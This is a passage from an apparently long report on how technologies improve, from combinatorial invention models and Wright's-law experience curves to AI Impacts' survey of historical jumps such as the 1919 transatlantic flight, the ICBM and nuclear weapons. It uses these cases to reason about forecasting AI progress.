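Koppl and colleagues used the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. People had been modifying and combining goods since the Stone Age, much as inventors later combined the glider and the internal combustion engine into the airplane. On this account, the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen eventually and needed no special cause in eighteenth-century England. Even with combinations limited to four goods, the simulated economy grew slowly for centuries and then took off. But they chose the parameters to fit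 the history of world output, so the match is weak evidence for the mechanism. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls the equation a curve-fitting exercise and objects that its fixed parameters leave out inventors, entrepreneurs and institutions. He points out that bad enough institutions could reduce the chance of success to zero.

Curves that rise to infinity have a poor record as forecasts. Koppl and colleagues recall a 1960 article by von Foerster and others, which extrapolated world population and predicted "doomsday" on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate has been falling since about 1970, as rising incomes began to slow growth instead of speeding it up. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted a similar curve to US patents, and it reached infinity in 2027. They then showed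 that this explosion easily disappears. If inventions become unusable once enough newer ones have appeared, the pool of combinable inventions stops growing and the total number of inventions rises only in a straight line.

A more basic limit is the work of finding out which combinations are any good. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that people can generate far more potential ideas than they can turn into usable ones. While there are few ideas, people can investigate all of them, and progress accelerates as the ideas multiply. Once there are more ideas than the available people and money can test, the pace depends on those resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that discusses both Weitzman's model and the equation, notes that growth in GDP per head has been remarkably steady for a hundred years, which is hard to reconcile with unlimited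 acceleration.

Data on individual inventions also support Weitzman. Taalbi used two trade journals to collect 3,086 innovations by 1,493 Swedish organizations between 1908 and 2016. An organization with twice as many past innovations produced new ones about twice as fast, which implies exponential growth. The relationship was steeper only at the start. The study compares organizations, so it doesn't settle how fast a whole economy can innovate.

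Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026), in *The gold-rush effect*, studied the total numbers of European patents and scientific publications since 1980. Both grew roughly exponentially, but output per active inventor or author stayed about the same, so the growth came from more people. They think discoveries attracted the newcomers. Growing research budgets could also have done so. Either way, the supply of inventors seems to determine the pace of invention, so forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether AI systems can do inventors' work.

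More combinations don't bring proportionally better products, either. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats ideas as recipes of varying quality. With N ingredients there are 2^N possible recipes, so ten more ingredients multiply the number by 1,024. But what matters is the best recipe, and very good ones are rare. In the simplest case, the quality of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number evaluated, and

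log(2^N) = N × log 2

so each new ingredient adds about the same amount of quality. An explosive number of combinations then produces only steady improvement, unless the number of ingredients is itself growing exponentially.

### A simulation of research projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, built a simulation in which better technology also speeds up research. *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* describes it as a set of projects, each of which is a list of tasks of various types. When civilization finishes a project, it gets a bonus that lets it do some new types of task and do some old ones faster. The program generates the projects, speeds and bonuses at random.

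Some rules slow progress. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks, the easy projects run out first, and the faster civilization already does a task, the less likely the next bonus is to improve on that speed. Other rules speed it up, since each bonus makes later projects quicker and opens up new ones, some of them easy. The user can also let research effort grow with the number of finished projects or with the general level of technology.

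The number of completed projects usually grew exponentially or faster. In some runs it followed a clear exponential trend and then turned almost vertical. But the share of tasks that research had made faster typically rose from 0 to 100 percent unevenly but roughly linearly. A forecaster tracking that share in the simulation would have seen fairly steady progress even while the number of completed projects exploded.

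Growth took off even when Kokotajlo made a substantial fraction of task types permanently impossible to improve, and he wasn't sure why. He had first thought that growth took off when research removed the last few bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, would suggest this, because if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. One possible reason growth still took off is that some projects need none of the tasks that can't be improved. Those projects can be finished ever faster, and they count as much as any other project, even if the most important ones are held back.

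He acknowledged that the simulation was his first coding project and that he had looked at only a handful of runs, without comparing them systematically. He worried that the results might depend on the probability distributions he had picked in haste. He had never seen the simulation produce steady exponential growth followed by stagnation, a common pattern in real technologies, but he had not looked very hard. The simulation also gives every project a single list of tasks, although people can often reach the same result another way, for example by replacing some of the thinking with brute-force computer search.

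### Costs, substitutes and parts that don't fit

Fink's model can be extended to allow for substitutes. Suppose that each of the five parts a product needs has one substitute that would do equally well, and that substitutes arrive as randomly as everything else. If p is the share of parts available, the chance of having at least one of the two is 1 − (1 − p)², and the product needs that to happen five times:

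P ≈ [1 − (1 − p)²]^5

With substitutes, the chance that the product is buildable is 24 percent instead of 3 when half of all parts are available, and 82 percent instead of 33 when 80 percent are. Products become buildable earlier and arrive less bunched together. The chance rises by at most about 2 percentage points per new part, compared with nearly 5 without substitutes. Similarly, in Arthur's runs, circuits built from different parts often met the same needs. A sudden wave of new products is therefore most likely when they all depend on a part that nothing can replace.

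Fitting parts together takes work that none of these models includes. Five parts can interact in 10 pairs and ten parts in 45, and any pair may cause trouble. Taalbi allows for this by capping the number of elements that an organization combines. This work usually delays a product after its last part has arrived, and because the delay is longer for some products than others, it spreads out when they arrive. Forecasters also tend to undercount the missing parts, because some problems show up only when engineers put the known parts together. The American missile designers who went into development on false assurances made that mistake.

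Even when all of a product's parts exist, it may be too expensive to be worth building, as penicillin was when it took 300 flasks to make a gram. High costs can therefore delay products, but if several products share one expensive part, a fall in its price can make them all worth building at about the same time.

Even with these additions, complex products tend to come late and in clusters, and it still matters which simpler products people wanted first. The explosion in the total number of inventions is much less robust, because it happens only if people can test and use a rapidly growing number of combinations.

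A jump in AI is therefore most likely in a single ability, when developers get the last part it needs and can quickly fit the parts together. This is probably faster in software than in missiles or drug factories, because developers can copy and test software components at little cost. A test of that ability alone could show a jump. An average over many abilities that lack different parts would probably show only faster growth, unless one missing part was holding back most of them.

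## Learning from production and use

High costs can delay a product even after all its components exist, but in many industries costs fall as companies make more. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a particular airplane model in a particular plant falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Researchers have since found roughly the same pattern for many other products, and they call it Wright's law or the experience curve.

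### The experience curve

If x is the number of units made so far and C(x) is the cost of the latest one, Wright's law is

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

Doubling x always multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction of the cost saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20 percent as a typical learning rate. At that rate, b is about 0.32, and the 200th unit costs 80 percent as much as the 100th. Ten doublings multiply the cost by 0.8^10, so the 1,024th unit costs about 11 percent as much as the first.

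Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 to make and customers will pay $200. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the unit cost falls to $200 at about the 148th unit. By then the maker has spent about $43,000 and taken in about $30,000, so somebody has to cover a loss of about $13,000. Until somebody does, engineers can build the product, but not at a price customers will pay. With a learning rate of 10 percent, the unit cost reaches $200 only after about 40,000 units, and the loss by then is about $1.4 million.

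Governments have often covered that loss in wartime, as they did for synthetic rubber. Kline and Rosenberg say military funding also made jet aircraft, semiconductor manufacturing and the computer cheap enough for companies to develop.

### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) point out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that psychologists have found people speed up in much the same pattern when they repeat a task such as rolling cigars or reading inverted text.

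In factories with a lot of machinery, engineers' adjustments to the process matter more. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes the manufacture of battery cells for electric cars, which depends on hundreds of settings, and where tiny impurities can spoil the cells. The Nevada factory that Tesla and Panasonic launched in 2017 at first scrapped 80 to 90 percent of its output, and took years to get that down to 15 percent. If none of the scrap is recovered, cutting the scrap rate from 85 to 15 percent reduces the material used per good cell by more than 80 percent.

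Larger plants also tend to make each unit more cheaply. This saving depends on how much a plant makes each year, so it can disappear when production falls, whereas people keep at least some of what they have learned.

Another source of knowledge is operating a product rather than making it, which Rosenberg called "learning by using". His main example was aircraft. Airlines could find out only in service how long an engine would run safely between overhauls, and manufacturers could lengthen an aircraft once they knew how much its wings and engines could actually carry. The Comet's metal fatigue was another such lesson. These lessons don't always make a product cheaper to build, and a safety modification may make it more expensive, so they may not show up in a curve of unit costs, or may even appear as steps backwards.

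Together these savings can exceed those from the original invention. Kline and Rosenberg cite John Enos's study of four new oil refining processes, which found that introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year and that later improvements cut costs considerably faster. For light bulbs and semiconductor components, learning during production reduced costs more than fivefold.

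### Electric power

Kline and Rosenberg found no sudden major change in how power stations worked during the twentieth century, and thought most people would struggle to name any of the innovations that improved them. Yet by their figures, coal use per kilowatt-hour fell by an average of about 4 percent a year from 1910 to the 1960s.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) follows American coal plants from 1882 to 2006. The earliest turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years, then stayed at 32 to 34 percent from about 1960. Typical designs have a thermodynamic limit of about 46 percent, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment take away nearly a third of that. Most of the equipment already worked well, and hotter steam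 at higher pressure brought smaller and smaller gains, so companies had little reason to develop the materials it required. Some American plants had reached 40 percent in the 1960s, and the averages in Europe and Japan kept rising, so the American plateau seems to have been due more to economics than to physics.

Construction costs fell until 1970, then rose for 20 years, at least partly because of new pollution controls, even though companies kept building plants. The price of coal has no long-term trend, so fuel sets a minimum cost for electricity from these plants however much the builders learn. A forecaster who extended the efficiency curve in 1960 would have been wrong despite having 80 years of data.

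### Output or calendar time

A simpler alternative to Wright's law is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces. Economists call this Moore's law, after the similar trend in computer chips.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They treated each year as the present, fitted each formula to the data from earlier years, and compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison.

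Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws might be hard to tell apart. If cost falls at a steady rate m per year and total output to date grows at a steady rate g, then cost also follows Wright's law, with

b = m / g

For example, if total output doubles every three years and cost falls by about 7 percent a year, cost falls by 20 percent with every doubling. Either law describes that industry perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so they could not tell whether growing output or the passage of time explained the fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law made only slightly better forecasts, and in most cases the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

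If output suddenly grows faster, Wright's law implies that costs will fall faster too, while Moore's law implies that they won't.

The regularity of these trends is some evidence against frequent jumps, but the sample is biased toward smooth progress. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of data and its unit stayed the same throughout, so a product that changed into something quite different would not have qualified.

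### Does output cause the savings?

A company that makes more may learn to make it more cheaply. But a lower price also brings more customers, and then the fall in cost causes the output. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed that this generally makes learning look stronger than it is. Suppose that cost falls at a rate a for reasons unrelated to output, such as better materials from another industry, while experience lowers it further with the true exponent b. Sales would grow at a rate g anyway, and they rise by another e percent for each 1 percent fall in price. A researcher who plots cost against total output will then measure

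b(measured) = (a + bg) / (g + ae)

If a is zero, this gives the true b. Suppose instead that the industry learns nothing from production, so b is zero, and that a is 5 percent a year, g is 10 percent a year and e is 1. The measured exponent is still 0.05/0.15, or one-third, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21 percent, about the usual published figure.

Funk and Magee (2015) provide the most direct evidence that cost can fall without production. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially. The improvements came from deliberate research and development, through new materials, process changes and smaller features. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Funk credits new materials with most of the rapid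 gains. All 13 technologies were science-based, so the study shows that production isn't always necessary for such improvements, but not how often it is.

Adding a steady yearly trend to the calculation usually fails to separate learning from other progress. When output grows exponentially, the logarithm of total output is almost a straight line over time, and so is hard to distinguish from the trend. Researchers need cases where output rose or fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

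Lafond and colleagues studied military production in the Second World War, using data on more than 500 products as well as 152 monthly records of the labor needed to build ships, aircraft and vehicles. Battlefield needs drove demand for weapons, which rose sharply and then fell. Ford began building its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and made far fewer by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car kept falling. This fits the idea that experience matters, and not just the current scale of production.

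A steady trend unrelated to experience accounted for about a third of the fall in labor per unit and 60 percent of the fall in unit cost. After allowing for that trend, the learning rate was about 14 percent for labor but only about 4 percent for unit cost. Results also varied a great deal between products. Prices rose for the clothing and other common goods that the Quartermaster department bought, which factories had long been making.

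These results depend on Lafond and colleagues' estimates of how much experience manufacturers had before the war. They also had no monthly figures for research on each product, so some of what they attribute to experience may be the effect of research that grew alongside production. Earlier studies of the war also give reasons for caution. Economists used the Liberty cargo ships as a standard example of learning until Peter Thompson collected better records of the shipyards' equipment and found that the equipment explained most of the productivity gain. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped rising when production was scaled down, unlike at Ford.

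Barwick and colleagues studied a more recent case, subsidies for electric cars. A battery supplier whose customers live in a country with generous subsidies gains experience faster, for a reason unrelated to its own efficiency. If experience lowers costs, that supplier's costs should fall faster than those of suppliers elsewhere. Using sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, they first estimated a learning rate of 7.5 percent and later revised it to 9.2 percent. Halving the cost takes about 145 times as much cumulative output at 9.2 percent, compared with less than nine times as much at 20 percent.

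In the earlier version of the study, experience in making batteries explained 35.5 percent of the fall in battery costs, and progress across the industry explained 39.9 percent. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the study inferred them from car prices. Even this modest learning rate set off a feedback loop. Subsidies without learning would have raised electric car sales by about 30 percent, but subsidies and learning together raised them by 170 percent.

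It is also unclear how much companies learn from one another's experience. Anderson, Leslie and Wolak, in *Measuring the Impact of Own and Others' Experience on Project Costs*, studied American wind farms built from 2001 to 2015. They found that a company's costs fell as it gained experience, but found no evidence that its costs fell as other companies gained experience. In such an industry, total output overstates what any one company has had the chance to learn.

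The evidence indicates that production lowers costs, though by less than simple experience curves suggest, and that this effect comes partly from research. In a study of chemical plants described by Lafond and colleagues, Sinclair and colleagues found that experience and cost were most closely linked in products that had their own research projects. Large output had made that research worth paying for. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) similarly objects to using total deployment as a stand-in for every cause of falling costs, since different components of a product may get cheaper in different ways.

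### Why tightly linked designs improve slowly

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modelled how cost falls with the number of attempts at improvement, without including output. In the case of a single part, the cost can be anything from 0 to 1. Each attempt gives the part a new cost at random, and engineers keep the change only if the new cost is lower. If the present cost is c, an attempt succeeds with probability c and a successful attempt saves c/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. Once the cost has halved, attempts succeed half as often and each success saves half as much. After many attempts, the cost is roughly inversely proportional to their number.

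Now suppose that changing one part also changes others, so that d parts get new costs at once. Engineers keep the change only if the total for all d is lower, and the chance of that shrinks roughly as c^d. The cost still falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of attempts, but the exponent is now

α = 1 / (γ × d*)

Here α plays the same role as b in Wright's law, γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and d* is the "design complexity". If every part affects the same number of parts, counting itself, d* is that number.

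| γ × d* | Saving per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The total number of parts in a product doesn't affect its long-run rate of improvement, although more parts prolong the slow start. In the model, a machine with a thousand nearly independent parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another.

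In most real designs, some parts are more interconnected than others. A part can get cheaper when engineers work on it directly or on another part that affects it, and the route that changes the fewest parts at once matters most. The part that needs the most simultaneous changes, even by its easiest route, becomes the bottleneck and sets d* for the whole design. In one simulated design of seven parts, the worst part could improve only when four parts changed together, while the next worst needed two. The worst part came to dominate the cost, which then fell in rare, large steps. In another design, four parts tied for worst, and their separate steps averaged out into a much steadier decline.

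Trial and error can produce sudden drops in cost when one part that is hard to improve accounts for most of the cost. But engineers in the model try changes at random, while real engineers use theory and earlier designs to avoid bad ideas. They can also redesign a product so that its parts interfere less with one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues proposed comparing the learning rates of real technologies with their design complexity, but they didn't do so, and γ is hard to measure separately.

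### How much learning can be compressed

Production of solar panels was doubling roughly every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote. If their cost fell only through experience, a sudden drop equal to ten years of progress would have required cumulative production to grow tenfold in a single year, which means making nine times as many panels in that year as in all previous years combined. An industry that depends on learning from production is therefore unlikely to see a large, sudden drop in cost, unless its costs are concentrated in one part that has been hard to improve.

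Even during the Second World War, manufacturing became more efficient quickly but without an obvious sudden jump. In Lafond's labor records, total output rose by roughly 20 percent a month on average, and the labor needed per unit fell by 6 to 7 percent a month, fast enough to halve it in less than a year. The United States achieved this by increasing production enormously, and plants still had to build each ship or aircraft before anyone could learn from it.

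Laboratory work has no such limit, because researchers can make many attempts at once without finding a customer for each. A single new material may improve a technology as much as years of small adjustments. Researchers can also go on improving a technology for years before it reaches the market, so someone who follows only the products on sale may see a sudden jump after steady progress in the laboratory. This matters for AI forecasts because extra money and computing power can speed up improvements that developers can test for themselves much more than improvements that depend on faults only users will find.

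## How gradual improvement produces sudden jumps

The cost records that Nagy and colleagues used favor smooth progress. From 2015, researchers at AI Impacts instead searched history for technologies that had improved abruptly, and worked out how abrupt each improvement was.

### The AI Impacts survey

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and searching Google Images for graphs with a sudden rise. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they also offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. For the more promising suggestions, they chose something to measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis, and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

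AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rule for turning a jump into years of earlier progress. For a trend that follows a straight line, it is

size of jump = (new record − old record) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the old record)

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend had been rising by two units a year, and the new record is 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the equivalent of the 100 years is the time the old growth rate would have needed to multiply the record by the same factor. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once has a jump of zero years.

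AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from an established trend. Many records failed that test because the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that almost any new record could have been far from the best prediction.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can cause a jump on several measures.

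| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
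| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year, which is about 1 percent in a decade and 10 percent in a century. This average gives every trend equal weight. Pooling all the years instead gives a rate of about 0.02 percent, mainly because a few trends go back thousands of years, with poor data for most of that time. On average, large robust jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

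All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. But the researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history. Even with these biases, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, came to think that jumps were more common than she had expected, partly because the team had found many where it was not looking for them.

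### The first flight across the Atlantic

Four of the ten events concern how fast something could cross the Atlantic. The clearest is the first nonstop flight, in 1919. Until then the fastest way for a person to cross was by ship, and ships improved slowly. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives steamship crossing times of more than 10 days in the late 1830s and about 6 by the 1870s, so speed rose by a little over 1 percent a year. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and by 1909 the record was about 26 knots, or 30 miles an hour.

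The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 could also reach about 30 miles an hour, but early planes flew only a few hundred feet. Over the next 16 years aircraft became faster and could fly farther, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record, because a nonstop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. In May 1919 a crew crossed in several hops, but the trip took more than ten days, longer than by liner. A few weeks later John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across nonstop in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

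To see how much earlier progress a fourfold gain represents, suppose that the ship record had been growing by 2 percent a year. The time it would have needed is

ln(4) / ln(1.02) ≈ 70 years

The size of the jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on how one models the earlier trend. The steamship *Oregon* set a record of 18.6 knots in 1884, and the record had reached 26 knots by 1909, which is growth of about 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, the jump equals about 95 years of progress, after subtracting the ten years since the last ship record. With a straight line through the same two records, it equals about 260 years. AI Impacts used a longer series and got 351 years. The record clearly jumped, but the number of years could be off by a factor of three or more.

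In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found that the size of a jump in round-the-world travel time depended on the trend he measured it against. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was only 1 year ahead of a straight-line trend, but 27.5 years ahead of an exponential one. The straight line is less believable because it would later have predicted negative travel times.

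None of this required a sudden improvement in aircraft. Suppose that planes match the speed of ships at some date but need another w years to get the range. If the speeds of planes and ships grow at continuous rates a and s, planes pull ahead by a factor of e^((a − s)w) before anyone can use them for the crossing. Ships would need (a − s)w/s years to make up that gap, so

size of jump in years = w × (a/s − 1)

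In the table below, ships and planes both start at 30 miles an hour. Ships get 2 percent faster each year and planes get 9 percent faster, which is about the rate that would connect the Wright brothers' top speed in 1903 to Alcock and Brown's average speed in 1919.

| Wait for enough range | Plane, mph | Ship, mph | Size of jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 30 | 30 | none |
| 5 years | 46 | 33 | 17 years |
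| 10 years | 71 | 37 | 34 years |
| 16 years | 119 | 41 | 54 years |

The longer the threshold holds back the faster technology, the bigger the jump when that technology crosses it. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' plane had had the range to cross the ocean in 1903, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the ships'. Even that overstates the plane's lead, because 30 miles an hour was its top speed, while the liners' figure was an average over the whole crossing.

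The jump also occurred only in the record. AI Impacts counted any crossing that could carry a living person, including one by a converted bomber. Travelers could not buy a ticket for a regular airplane service across the North Atlantic until 1939.

### A jump that people could have predicted

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, aircraft had been the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic. By Grace's rough calculation, the missile cut the trip between Moscow and New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

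A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, as a thrown ball does, so its range depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the best launch angle is 45 degrees, and the horizontal speed needed to cover a distance R is

v = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a distance of 1,600 miles, this gives about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft crossing in AI Impacts' data before then was at 288 knots, so any missile that could cross the ocean at all was going to break the record by a factor of more than 20. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* makes the same check in reverse. To keep the jump below 100 years, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometers.

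Rockets had been faster than aircraft for more than a decade. Germany's V-2, first used in 1944, flew several times faster than any plane, but its range was only about 200 miles. Grace concludes that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast a jump. Forecasting the 1919 flight would have required extrapolating speed and range separately, but physics linked the missile's speed to its range, so a forecaster could work out the minimum size of the jump in advance and needed the trend only to estimate the date. Secrecy about Soviet rockets made the date harder to estimate.

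The missile did not have to cause a jump. If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, or if rockets had taken much longer to reach the necessary range, the new record might have been close to the old one. A large jump needs both a rapidly improving technology and a threshold far above the current record.

### New physics, a mistaken limit and an oversized ship

Nuclear weapons were a jump of a different kind, because they used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from roughly half that of TNT to about twice. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. Grace (2015),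 in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have the chain reaction in mind. A nuclear pile passes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as workers add fuel. This is a threshold within one device, unrelated to the history of explosives.

Cost did not jump in the same way. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including the factories and research. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb and the nuclear price comes from an anecdote, but the atomic bomb was clearly not thousands of times cheaper. Costs fell later, and *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number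 of deaths.

Governments had not spent decades developing weaker nuclear weapons first, because hardly anyone knew such weapons were possible. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible. Once people took the idea seriously, they found it was worth a significant share of national income. As Grace (2015) puts it, people discovered nuclear weapons after it was already cost-effective to build them. A forecaster could not have predicted the jump by extrapolating the power of chemical explosives, but a physicist who knew about fission in 1939 might have had several years' warning.

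Physicists overlooked the potential for better superconductors partly because of theory. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one, mercury, in 1911. It had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, and over the following decades the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. The standard theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who had been testing oxides instead of the usual metal alloys, found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. The next year other researchers found a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, that superconducted above 90 kelvin. The gain of roughly 60 kelvin equaled about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

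The 1986 discovery gave physicists a family of materials that few had thought worth searching, and they quickly tried variations on it. By 1988 the record temperature for superconductivity was about 125 kelvin. The first ceramic was only modestly ahead of the old trend. It was 26 years ahead, but the trend was too uneven for AI Impacts to call the jump robust. So it was hard to predict the later rise from the temperature records alone, though a physicist who understood why the material was surprising had about a year's notice.

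The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* because he thought it was a good idea, and it required no new physics or surprising discovery. It was 211 meters long, almost twice the length of earlier ships, and weighed about five times as much as any of them. Brunel meant it for voyages to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic on that route. Its holds never filled, it lost money for years, and in 1864 its owners sold it for laying telegraph cables. It went on to lay the second successful Atlantic cable, which is another of the ten events on AI Impacts' list.

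Estimates of how far Brunel's *Great Eastern* was ahead of its time differ by a factor of more than 30. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But warships were growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and if other ships were too, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Sempere instead looked at the ships that followed and found that none exceeded its length until 1899, 41 years later. His figure seems the most informative of the three, because it shows how long demand took to catch up with what a shipyard could already build. In this report's terms, a ship of that size was implementable by 1858, but there was almost no demand for one.

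### Where the jumps were

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but is not the main purpose of the work. A measure of performance, such as the weight of cotton cleaned per person per day, is close to that purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Average jumps per trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
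| Technical feature, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Three of the trends measured overall value, taking costs into account, and none of them had a jump. AI Impacts suggests that when people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones. The data on ship speeds support this. During the 68 years covered by Blue Riband data, when companies were competing for speed, the record jumped only once, by just ten years' worth of progress.

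The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Seventeen of the jumps are in the size of naval ships, and all of them disappear if one fits a hyperbola to the data. At least 20 more are in building heights, and some of those are the same pyramid or tower counted on four overlapping measures. Value is also much harder to measure than size, so the researchers are more likely to have missed jumps in value.

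The choice of task matters within a single technology too. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. Ships took more than a week, so the cable was far faster for short messages, but texts of more than about 1,400 words arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts found a jump of 2,085 years using a message of 140 characters, but would have found none using a long newspaper article.

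AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, although smaller steps are common. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million catalog records of electronic components to track the level that the top 1 percent of products reached on 29 properties, such as memory speed. It looked for rises of more than about a quarter. Of 63 periods of such rises, 49 lasted a single year. On average, 79 percent of the gain over the three years beginning with a large rise came in the first year.

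Those percentages are less striking than they look. In a wider sample of 204 properties, only 11 percent of the yearly observations were large rises, so if the rises had occurred at random, about nine in ten would have stood alone. A three-year period chosen to begin with a large rise will also tend to have most of its gain at the beginning. But other researchers have found the same pattern of steps and pauses, and *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model based on it, called Step And Wait.

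M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict when the next large rise would come. They started with each property's own history. Adding 20 market indicators, including competition between manufacturers, made the forecasts worse. The missile's jump was predictable because the physics was known, but a product catalog usually contains no comparable information.

### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

In a quick count, Grace found that the rate of progress had changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.4. Grace suggests that a jump is therefore a sign of more fast progress to come, but says the pattern needs checking.

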